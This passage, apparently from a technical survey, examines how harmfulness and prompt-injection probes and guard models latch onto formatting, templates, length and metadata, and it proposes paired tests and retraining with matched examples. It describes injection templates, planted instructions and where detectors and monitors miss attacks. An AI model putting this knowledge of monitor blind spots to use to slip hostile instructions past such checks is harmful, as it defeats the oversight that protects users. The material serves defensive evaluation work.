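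Formatting also carries associations, because some markup is much more common in certain kinds of text. *SteerRM* (2026), a study of reward models (models that score replies during training), gives examples from a sparse autoencoder. One feature responds strongly to markdown headers and code blocks in software documentation. An automatic labeller described another as representing data structures and functions in programming, but that feature also responds to the underscores and asterisks that mark emphasis, including some in ordinary prose. Bold text could therefore move an activation slightly towards "programming" when the request is unrelated to programming.

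Code formatting can raise or lower a harmfulness score, depending on the training data. If the harmful examples are plain sentences and most of the code appears in harmless questions, code formatting will tend to lower the score. If the training data is about cyberattacks, it could raise the score.

### Sentence patterns without any markup

The evidence on harmfulness probes themselves concerns phrasing, which is easy to confuse with formatting. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in the final layer. Each probe learned to separate one harmful dataset from either Alpaca or Dolly, two harmless collections of ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

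The rewritten prompts are harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe does not flag. These are the results for probes that used Dolly as the harmless dataset:

| Model | Accuracy on original data | AdvBench rewrites | HarmBench rewrites | MaliciousInstruct rewrites | JailbreakBench rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.3–100% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 37.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3–100% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
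| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.6–100% | 29.2% | 30.5% | 32.0% | 16.5% |

On Gemma, the probes flagged between 63% and 82% of the harmless rewrites. Probes trained with Alpaca did no better, flagging between 63.5% and 92% across the three models.

The paper is inconsistent about which label counts as correct. According to its description of the set-up, a probe that detected harm itself should do much worse on the rewrites, which would be true only if they were still labelled harmful. But the follow-up experiment uses "harmless" as the correct label, and the paper's plots show the rewrites' activations close to those of the original harmful prompts. Both suggest that the low accuracies reflect false alarms.

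Wang and colleagues define "instructional patterns" as structural formatting and phrasing, but their experiment changed only words and sentence structure. It did not test markdown, code or JSON. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, the accuracy of the Alpaca-trained probes rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. They conclude that the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased.

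That conclusion is plausible, but the paraphrasing test has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacement words that look or sound like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some rewrites are odd sentences that still resemble the harmful ones in spelling, and paraphrasing may have repaired them. They also don't report how the probes classify paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. Similar probes detected at most 30.5% of HarmBench when they had not been trained on it, so these probes tend to classify unfamiliar harmful text as harmless. That tendency could explain some of the recovery, and the probes might also miss paraphrased harmful requests.

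Individual words also affect probe scores. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases separated the same pairs of datasets with 84% to 100% accuracy, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. The probes Tsatsos tested had a milder version of this problem. They clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Since probes are this sensitive to wording, an experiment can isolate the effect of formatting only if the words stay the same.

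### Layout as a shortcut

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a controlled test of layout, but for probes that detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user, not whether it is harmful. Devbunova trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B's last-token activations. The test prompts came from benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and structured maths problems, and the ordinary prompts were first messages from real chats, sampled to match the benchmark prompts in length.

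Devbunova then had a language model rewrite the ordinary prompts as benchmark-style questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. When the language model changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. In this case, layout affected the probe far more than linguistic style did.

Small layout details also affected the probe's results. Some of the first rewrites accidentally contained pre-filled answers, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests. After Devbunova removed those answers, the share rose to 94–95%.

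The reliance on layout came from the choice of training examples. A probe that Devbunova trained on data with both kinds of prompt in both layouts misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two kinds of prompt, at least in these datasets.

The rewrites don't test formatting alone, since adding four answer options also adds words and changes the end of the prompt. They also don't measure how a harmfulness probe responds to a code fence. The mechanism still carries over, because harmfulness datasets can have the same flaw. If the harmful prompts are one-line commands and the harmless ones come from chat logs full of lists and pasted code, layout predicts the label there too.

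### Harmless notices in an attack's formatting

Kale and Vishwanath tested this mechanism on prompt-injection probes. Besides the clean twins, they built look-alikes from one of AgentDojo's attack templates. The template puts the attacker's request in a pair of tags, introduces it as an important message from the user, and signs it with the user's name. A look-alike keeps all three features but replaces the request with a harmless notice, such as one saying that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.

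The table compares three classifiers in applications covered by the training data. All three learned from the same standard data, but the text-only classifier used word and word-pair counts from the latest tool output instead of activations. The first three columns of results use the default threshold of 0.5. The last two show how well each classifier ranks an attack above its clean twin, with and without the template.

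| Classifier | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | AUROC, attack in template | AUROC, attack as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Probe with a stronger weight penalty | 59% | 95% | 81% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Text-only classifier | 51% | 81% | 59% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

(Medians over the six models.)

The 98% figure overstates the effect of formatting because the standard probe also flags most clean twins. The look-alikes raise the median by 18 points for the standard probe, 36 for the more heavily penalised probe and 30 for the text-only classifier.

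The AUROC columns give a second estimate by comparing the same malicious request with and without the template. Removing the template lowers the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12, so some of the probes' apparent performance comes from the template. The probes still rank most plain-text attacks above their twins, so they also respond to the request itself.

The text-only classifier learned the shortcut from word counts, so the shortcut is in the training data and doesn't depend on how language models represent formatting. In the standard data, the attack templates appear only in positive examples, and the negatives are ordinary tool outputs. A template therefore predicts the positive label almost perfectly, and any classifier that can detect it can reduce its training error by relying on it. The activations may still make the cue easier or harder to pick up, but these figures can't show whether they do,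 because the classifiers differ in more than their inputs.

In new applications, the text-only classifier still relied on the template as a shortcut, scoring most look-alikes above their clean twins. It flagged only 3% of the look-alikes and none of the plain-text attacks because its scores had generally fallen below the threshold.

The template mixes visual formatting with whole sentences, so these results don't show how much the tags contribute. Kale and Vishwanath also put harmless notices after two much shorter wrappers, a to-do label and an imitation system-message heading. The probe with the stronger penalty flagged a median 92% of these notices in familiar applications and 69% in new ones, compared with 59% and 39% of clean twins. Evidently, a label of a few tokens can have a large effect on an injection probe if the label appeared only in attacks during training.

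A stricter threshold prevents many of the false alarms. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and 14% of harmless instructions in familiar applications. The more heavily penalised probe flagged 44% and 24%. These rates are still many times the 1% target, so a monitor of this kind would keep sending harmless messages to its second check because of their wrapper.

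### Probes trained inside a template

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, report a result that seems to point the other way. Their probes use a reasoning model's activations on the prompt and on its written reasoning to predict whether its final answer will be harmful. They compared three kinds of training data:

- existing conversations inserted into a fixed template, which says that a conversation follows and ends with "The above content is"
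- the same conversations in the model's normal chat format
- the model's own reasoning and answers, which are expensive to generate and label

The table gives the AUROC on the same test set for three of their seven models.

| Model and readout | Fixed template | Normal chat format | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 53.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, maximum | 96.6% | 96.1% | 96.8% |
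| Qwen3-14B, last token | 74.7% | 84.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, maximum | 95.9% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, last token | 85.6% | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, maximum | 86.2% | 92.5% | 96.3% |

With a maximum over tokens, probes trained on templates scored within 2.6 points of probes trained on the model's own answers for all five Qwen and Llama models. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that their probes extract the concept of harmfulness and don't overfit to the formatting.

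The result is good evidence that a pooled probe trained in one wrapper can work in another. It doesn't contradict the look-alike tests, because the same template surrounds harmful and harmless examples and so can't predict the label. Together, the two sets of results suggest that formatting causes the most error when it differs between the classes in training, and much less when it differs only between training and use.

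However, the maximum readout lost 10.1 and 11.7 points with template training on the two Gemma models, although averaging over tokens kept the gap within 2.4 points. The last-token probes did much worse on the Qwen and Llama models, losing 15 to 36 points. The first two columns use the same conversations and labels, yet Qwen3-4B differs by 21 points between them, so part of that loss comes from the wrapper itself. The template always ends in the same four words, so a probe trained at that point is used on activations that follow quite different text.

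The comparison also reports only AUROC, so it can't show whether a new format moves scores past a fixed threshold. The template is plain prose, so this experiment doesn't test markdown, code or JSON.

### Markup, JSON and code in text-based guards

Researchers have tested these formats directly on guard models, which are separate classifiers that read text rather than another model's activations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors of this kind on harmless text. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. But it flagged 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo, which are written in YAML (a layout of field names and values), and 66.9% of JSON outputs from a customer-service benchmark. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a short record whose only message was that a password had been updated.

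Those comparisons change the content along with the format, so Liu also edited the formatting alone:

| Detector and text | Edit | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, software README files | Markup removed | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, software README files | Markup removed | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo outputs | YAML field names removed | 20.0% | 6.7% |

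PIGuard's detection rate on AgentDojo stayed at about 74% at the default threshold after the field names were removed, even though its false-alarm rate fell. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, it caught only 3.0% of injections without the field names, up from 2.1% with them. Cleaning up the format mostly moved harmless text below the default threshold and did little to rank attacks above the highest-scoring harmless outputs. The edits also change more than formatting, because removing tables, badges and links shortens a file, and removing field names takes out words.

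Liu also found a sign that what detectors learn is tied to the format of their training examples. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in the customer-service outputs, but only as short prompts. Inside the JSON outputs, PIGuard detected those 53 attacks 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time, so training on the attack text gave no advantage in the new format.

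In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran a stricter test on guards that approve or block an agent's tool calls. The original calls list their arguments in JSON. A program rewrote each call as a line of Python or a shell command, then converted it back to confirm that the tool and arguments were the same. The user's request, the earlier conversation, the agent's explanation and the label didn't change. As controls, they either added a trailing space to the original call or added a tool definition without changing the call.

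The table gives results for harmless calls in AgentDojo. The first five guards are specialised models, and the last two are general-purpose ones.

| Guard | False alarms, original | Change in Python form | Change in shell form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 points | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
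| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Putting calls in shell form changed TS-Guard's verdict from approved to blocked on 196 of 868 harmless calls. Its detection rate for harmful calls rose by 6.6 points, but because of the false alarms, the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless calls fell from 90.3% to 82.9%. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are weaker examples, because their designers built them to judge whole plans or action histories, and they already did badly on the original calls.

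StepGuard's results hardly changed, although it is as small as AgentDoG and was also trained on calls in JSON. Its training data paired the same context with different actions, which may have taught it to attend to the action. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that five guards are too few to determine which property explains the difference. The general-purpose models' stable verdicts show that a language model can recognise the same action in different notation. Format-independent information could therefore be available to a probe on such a model, though whether the probe uses it depends on how the probe is trained.

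Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for activation probes, which would put the same harmful and harmless requests in plain text, a code fence and a JSON field and report both error rates at a fixed threshold. The jailbreak templates that Doda tested come closest for harmful requests, but they change wording, length and position all at once. The size and direction of a code block's effect on a harmfulness probe's miss rate are therefore unknown. The guard results suggest that injection detectors are more likely to raise false alarms on structured text than to miss attacks in it, because injection attacks often contain markup too. A probe trained on plain one-sentence harmful requests could just as easily score a harmful request in a JSON field too low.

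## Tests that vary length, format or position and hold the request fixed

The missing experiment on code blocks would take little effort to run, and the same design works for length, system prompts and position in the conversation. A tester scores each request in its original form and again in an altered one. If the alteration leaves the request unchanged, any difference in score must come from the presentation.

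### A test procedure

A developer with a trained harmfulness probe and a threshold in use could proceed as follows:

1. Fit a no-model baseline to the training data, using facts such as token count, turn number, and the presence of a system prompt or code fence.
2. Collect harmful and harmless requests that played no part in training the probe.
3. Change one property at a time, by adding unrelated text, putting the request in a code block, adding a system prompt or moving the request to a later turn. Then combine the changes.
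4. Check that every version still asks for the same thing.
5. Score all versions with the same probe and the deployed threshold.
6. Report how far each request's score moved, which decisions changed in each direction, and the AUROC within bands of similar length.

The baseline is worth fitting even on carefully matched data. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that character count alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.654, because the harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8.

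Their study measured refusal rates rather than probe scores, but its check for length would also work on a probe's flags. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels only among requests of similar length, then compared the real gap in refusal rates with the gaps under shuffled labels. Shuffling across the whole dataset would also break the link between label and length, so a probe that relied entirely on length would still show a larger gap with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

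Zhang and colleagues also show why the test needs requests that the probe was not fitted on. They fitted a probe on plain requests and tested it on altered versions of the same requests. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on all four models. When they kept the test requests out of the fit, the separation fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and they withdrew the earlier result. An altered request can have an activation close to the original's, so the probe had partly learned to recognise individual requests.

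AUROC within a length band compares harmful and harmless requests with similar token counts, so the ranking can't come from length. In the earlier two-feature example, where the score was 2u + 2z, the AUROC is 0.98 over all lengths and 0.92 within any narrow band, which is the value for content alone. But AUROC within a band doesn't show whether scores drift with length. At a threshold of 0, the same probe flags 2% of harmless prompts with z = −1 and 50% of those with z = 1, although both bands have the same AUROC. A report therefore needs to give each band's error rates at the deployed threshold alongside its AUROC.

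Another option is to match lengths before testing. Devbunova's benchmark prompts initially had a median length of 248 characters, and her chat prompts had a median of 113. She divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat prompts for each bin. *Skin-Deep* (2026) matches 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts by token count. Its harmful and harmless prompts still come from different collections, so matching removes length as a cue but leaves any difference in style between the sources.

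### A paired example

In a hypothetical test, a developer uses a probe to score 200 harmless requests, once as plain text and once inside a code block. The probe flags 4 of them as plain text and 14 in a code block, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 7%.

| | Not flagged in code block | Flagged in code block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged as plain text | 184 | 12 | 196 |
| Flagged as plain text | 2 | 2 | 4 |
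| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Only the 14 requests whose decision changed tell us anything about the direction of the effect. If the code block made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to gain or lose a flag. The chance that at most 2 of 14 would lose one is

(1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0065

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.013. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

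The p-value depends on how many requests gained a flag and how many lost one, so a report that gives only the two false-alarm rates, 2% and 7%, leaves out information needed for the test. With the same rates, p would be 0.002 if 10 requests had gained a flag and none had lost one, but 0.031 if 14 had gained one and all 4 original flags had disappeared.

A small p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points. At the central estimate, putting a million harmless requests in code blocks would raise the number flagged from 20,000 to 70,000.

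The harmful requests need their own table, showing misses instead of false alarms. There must also be enough of them for some decisions to change. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 5 of 100 refusal verdicts changed, all in the same direction, and the exact test gave p = 0.06, the smallest value possible with five changes.

### When every score shifts

The rise from 2% to 7% could happen without any change in AUROC. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have the same spread but average 2 higher. A threshold 2.05 above the harmless mean flags 2% of harmless requests. If a code block raises every score by 0.58, the gap between the two groups stays the same, and so does AUROC. But the threshold is now only 1.48 above the harmless mean, so the probe flags 7% of harmless requests.

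| | Plain text | Code block |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False alarms | 2% | 7% |
| Detection | 48% | 70% |

The ranking is the same in both formats, and mixing the formats doesn't reveal much either. If half of each class is in code blocks, the AUROC is 0.91.

However, a uniform upward shift can't remove a flag. Two requests in the paired example lost their flags, so their scores must have fallen. This is why the procedure includes each request's score change as well as the average.

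Two changes can have additive effects on a probe's scores without having additive effects on its error rates. If a system prompt also raised every score by 0.58, it would produce 7% false alarms on its own, like the code block. With both changes, the false-alarm rate would be 18%, not the 12% you would get by adding two 5-point increases to the original 2%. This is one reason to test changes jointly as well as one at a time.

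### Harmfulness probes on matched requests

The closest fixed-threshold test of harmfulness probes, in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), instead varies whether the request is harmful and keeps its topic and style roughly fixed. The main test has 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and legitimate work on the same topic. Schwarz fitted the probes to 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, and then kept the probes and threshold unchanged.

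On a variant of Llama-3.1-8B with modified refusal behaviour, the probe scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 58 of the 70 pairs, but it flagged all the harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. At the same threshold, it had flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. Across five models, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless partners.

A shift common to all the new requests explains at most part of the failure. When Schwarz refitted the threshold on some pairs and tested it on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Scores varied so much between pairs that a harmless request on one topic often outscored a harmful request on another. Even if a probe scores the harmful request higher within each pair, a single threshold may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones across pairs.

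The result also shows that a probe with a low false-alarm rate on one harmless dataset can have a higher rate on another. XSTest's questions contain alarming words, but in this test they were much easier for the probes to classify correctly than requests for legitimate work on a dangerous topic.

### Four metadata numbers and an injection probe

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested prompt-injection probes with a no-model baseline and matched controls, so their figures don't measure errors on harmful requests. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. At one step of each task, they planted an instruction in one of three places: a banner on the screenshot, the text that describes the page's elements, or the output of a tool. They trained a separate probe for each place to tell attacked steps from clean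 ones.

The baseline used the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step.

| Where the instruction appears | Probe AUROC | Baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Page description | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores come from the fourth number, which separates the classes by construction because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with added text. Computing it requires both versions of a step, but live traffic provides only one to the operator and the probe.

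Li and colleagues conclude that the two text datasets are invalid as tests of whether a probe detects malicious content. This baseline alone doesn't seem enough to support that conclusion, because the probes never had access to its decisive fourth number. For unpaired data, Li and colleagues recommend a baseline that uses only the other three numbers. It would be a fairer comparison here too, but they don't report its AUROC on the text attacks.

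A second comparison better supports their doubts. They replaced the planted instructions with harmless text of roughly the same length, such as a rate-limit notice, and scored both versions with the same probes. The AUROC for ranking attacks above harmless text was 0.355 for page descriptions and 0.362 for tool outputs. The probes scored the harmless version higher in 70% and 85% of the tasks, respectively. The lengths match only approximately, but a probe that had learned to recognise malicious instructions should not rank them below rate-limit notices.

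### Banners that differ only in their words

The banner probe needs a different control, because a banner adds almost no tokens to the prompt. Li and colleagues drew three substitute banners on the same screenshot, at the same step, with the same position, size and colour. One contained the attack's characters in scrambled order, one a harmless instruction of similar length, such as a tip about dismissing a message, and one had no text. They scored all three with the original probe.

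| Substitute banner | AUROC, substitute against clean steps | AUROC, attack against substitute | Tasks where the attack scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 | 55% |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 90% |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 100% |

The probe separated gibberish from clean steps exactly as well as it separated real attacks from them. Most of the main result could therefore come from a dense line of text being present. But the harmless instructions usually scored below the attacks, so the probe may also respond partly to meaning, or to visual features that scrambling preserves, such as the attacks' capital letters and punctuation.

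Li and colleagues' probe separated harmless instructions that looked like attacks from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.993. A looser control, which they had planned before training any probes, used ordinary banners such as maintenance notices and advertisements. Its AUROC was only 0.537, which suggested that the probe did not respond to harmless banners, but these banners differed from the attacks in colour, length and wording.

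The test set has only 20 tasks, each with one attacked step. The 95% interval for the scrambled comparison runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the data are compatible with a moderate preference in either direction. Li and colleagues computed the interval by resampling whole tasks, because steps within a task resemble each other and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Schwarz resamples whole pairs for the same reason.

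According to Li and colleagues, results like these can support the claim that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this kind of attack on this dataset, or that it distinguishes the attack banner from a blank one. They do not support the claim that the probe detects malicious content if the metadata baseline does at least as well as the probe, or if the interval for attacks against scrambled text includes 0.5. They also do not show that the probe ignores content, because only five harmless instructions were available for comparison. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report the baseline's AUROC, both comparisons for each substitute banner, and intervals based on whole tasks.

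They added the baseline and the three substitutes after seeing the 0.998 result, and they describe the rules as exploratory. A study that chose its controls in advance and used a few hundred tasks could provide stronger evidence.

### Edits that change more than they should

Testers add padding to change only a prompt's length, but the padding's topic can also affect the score. Putting the same padding around harmful and harmless requests, and repeating the test with several unrelated padding texts, helps separate the two effects. Scoring the padding by itself is also useful, because if a probe uses the maximum score over tokens and flags the padding alone, it will flag every request inside that padding.

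When a prompt's length changes, either the amount of harmful text or its share of the prompt must change too. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* combines four prompt lengths, from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with four harmful shares and several placements, and repeats each setting 128 times with new random draws. At a share of 5%, the harmful text grows from 30 tokens to 300 as the prompt gets longer. This design keeps dilution constant, but a test that keeps the request constant has to let its share fall as the prompt grows.

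A template wrapped around a request adds words that can themselves affect the model's response. Zhang and colleagues studied how models respond to requests with altered characters, which normally come in a template that announces the alteration, so they also tested the template around unaltered text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the template alone raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 83%, but on Qwen2.5-7B only from 11% to 12%. Without this control, they would have attributed the template's effect on Llama to the altered characters. A test of system prompts needs a similar control, such as a neutral system prompt of the same length.

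Truncation can remove the words that show a request's intent. For example, cutting "How can I kill a Python process?" after "kill" removes the part that makes it harmless. Truncation can also happen inside the probe's software. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-32B, Schwarz found that two mechanical edits to the characters lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.732 and 0.721. But the probe used only the first 64 tokens, and both edits made every request longer than that, so some or all of the drop could come from missing text. A control edit to function words, such as "the" and "of", kept nearly all requests within the limit and left the AUROC at 0.821.

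To check intent, Schwarz labelled all 450 pairs by hand, then gave the requests to a language model without the labels or probe scores. The model's answers matched 94.2% of the labels on individual requests. It rated only 72.1% of the pairs as having the same style of request, and for 49 pairs, some of its answers changed when the two requests swapped places. Checking whether an edited request still matches the original in other respects is harder than checking whether it is still harmful.

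Reformatting can also change the end of the user's text, where even a typing error can move a single-token probe's score, so for such a probe the test mixes the effects of code formatting and a new ending. Adding the same closing sentence after both the plain and the code-fenced version would make the final words identical. Automatic rewrites also need checking, because Devbunova's first rewrites accidentally contained answers, which changed the result.

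### The limits of a no-model baseline

A strong baseline shows that a probe could have used a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the probe did. For example, Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins showed that their injection probes had learned more than the seven numbers in the baseline.

Comparing cases that a baseline cannot tell apart can show whether a probe adds information beyond that baseline. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an AI agent's next action will leak protected information. On gpt-oss-20b, nearly all the actions just before a leak were reads of the protected file, and a flag for such reads predicted leaks about as well as the probe. But among all reads of that file, where the flag is always on, the probe still separated those that led to a leak from those that didn't.

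A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shortcut, either. Li and colleagues' metadata baseline reached only 0.614 on banners, yet the banner probe scored gibberish as highly as real attacks. The baseline had no information about the banner's appearance, so it could not reveal a shortcut based on appearance.

Matched pairs have a similar limitation, because they control only for what the two versions share. AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account in all the banking tasks. An attack contains that account and its clean twin does not, so a probe could tell them apart by recognising the string. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge this and did not test fresh accounts. They note that new applications share none of these strings with the training data. The standard probes still ranked most attacks above their clean twins in those applications, so memorised accounts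 can't explain the whole result.

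## Changing the training data or the threshold to reduce the reliance

The clean twins and look-alikes that exposed shortcuts in prompt-injection probes can also serve as training data, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. Moving the threshold is easier, but it changes only how many prompts the probe flags and leaves their ranking the same. Neither step changes the readout, so long prompts that dilute the signal still need a rolling window or long training prompts, and typing errors still need a fixed suffix or perturbed training text. Most of the evidence comes from injection probes.

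### How a matched example removes a shortcut

Suppose the training data contain 500 attacks, all in one template, and 1,500 ordinary harmless tool outputs. A probe can classify every example correctly by detecting the template. The developer first adds 500 harmless notices in the same template, then 500 attacks in plain text.

| Training data | Attacks among examples in the template | Attacks among examples outside it |
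|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 of 500 (100%) | 0 of 1,500 (0%) |
| With look-alikes | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0 of 1,500 (0%) |
| With look-alikes and plain-text attacks | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |

Once the look-alikes are in the training data, examples with the template can be harmless or attacks, but all examples without it are still harmless. A probe could therefore learn to flag only malicious requests that use the template, and would then miss plain-text attacks. Adding plain-text attacks to the training data prevents this. The template still doubles the chance that an example is an attack, but the request now distinguishes attacks from harmless examples whether or not the template is present, so the template adds little information.

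Clean twins do the same for position, by adding the same step of the same task to the negative class.

The attack is still longer than its clean twin, because the injection adds text. Look-alikes also add text, so they are closer to the attack in length. Kale and Vishwanath's no-model baseline had an AUROC of at most 0.75 against clean twins and 0.59 to 0.65 against look-alikes.

For each attack in AgentDojo's main template, the added training data included one clean twin, one look-alike and one plain-text version of the attack. It also included every other point in the clean runs. In familiar applications this came to roughly 2,000 to 2,500 examples per model, about a tenth the size of the original training set. The training and test look-alikes used different notices, so a probe could not pass the test by memorising the training notices.

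### Results of retraining

Kale and Vishwanath changed both the data and the classifier, replacing the standard probe with the more heavily penalised logistic regression. The logistic regression's results on the standard data make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Probe and applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks detected | AUROC, attack against twin |
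|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, familiar | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 0.87 |
| New classifier, standard data, familiar | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, matched data, familiar | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Standard probe, new | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 0.90 |
| New classifier, standard data, new | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 0.91 |
| New classifier, matched data, new | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 0.92 |

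(Medians over six models, at the default threshold of 0.5.)

In familiar applications, false alarms fell from 80% to 17% on clean twins and from 98% to 11% on look-alikes. The change in training data accounts for 42 of the 63 percentage points on twins and 84 of the 87 on look-alikes. Detection of plain-text attacks hardly changed, so the retrained probe did not just flag fewer prompts of every kind.

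The probe still flagged a third of the harmless instructions addressed to human readers, none of which were in its training data. That is far below the standard probe's 90%, but office email contains many such sentences, so a monitor there would still raise many false alarms.

The text-only classifier, which has no access to activations, improved in the same way. In familiar applications, training on the matched data cut its false alarm rate from 81% to 4% on look-alikes and from 51% to 8% on clean twins.

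### What each addition contributes

Kale and Vishwanath also added the parts one at a time, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. The first three results columns cover familiar applications, and the last covers new ones.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks detected, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
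| Plus clean examples from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Plus plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| Plus twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Plus all additions | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Adding one kind of harmless example to the training data mainly reduces false alarms on that kind. Adding clean twins cut false alarms by 35 points on twins but only 7 on look-alikes. Adding look-alikes cut them by 84 points on look-alikes and 20 on twins, probably because look-alikes are also harmless examples at the attack's position. Adding the same number of clean examples from other positions cut false alarms on twins by only 12 points, so matching the position matters more than adding harmless data.

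Adding plain-text attacks to training data that already included twins and look-alikes raised detection of plain-text attacks in new applications by only two points, less than the argument for adding them suggests. The standard data may already have covered this case, since one of AgentDojo's templates puts only a to-do label before the request.

In the ablation, look-alikes alone lowered detection of plain-text attacks in new applications from 87% to 60%, nearly the whole drop seen with the full set. The probe learns from look-alikes that instruction-like text is often harmless, and in an unfamiliar application it seems to misclassify some real attacks as a result.

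### New applications and other templates

The retrained probe detected 58% of plain-text attacks in new applications, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of this loss comes from the threshold. The retrained probe's scores are lower overall in new applications, but they separate plain-text attacks from their clean twins better than the standard probe's scores do, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks.

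The low false-alarm rates in new applications partly reflect the same drop in scores. With each probe's threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, median detection of attacks in the main template rose from about 60% to 70% in new applications, and from 55% to 96% in familiar ones. The change in new applications varied between models, with detection rising from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but falling from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

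The repair also transfers only partly to other templates. All the training look-alikes used the main template, so the probe saw the to-do label and the imitation system-message heading only in attacks. On harmless notices in those two templates, matched data cut the new classifier's false alarms from 92% to 49% in familiar applications and from 69% to 21% in new ones. Kale and Vishwanath suggest training on look-alikes in every template, which would cover the templates the developer knows about.

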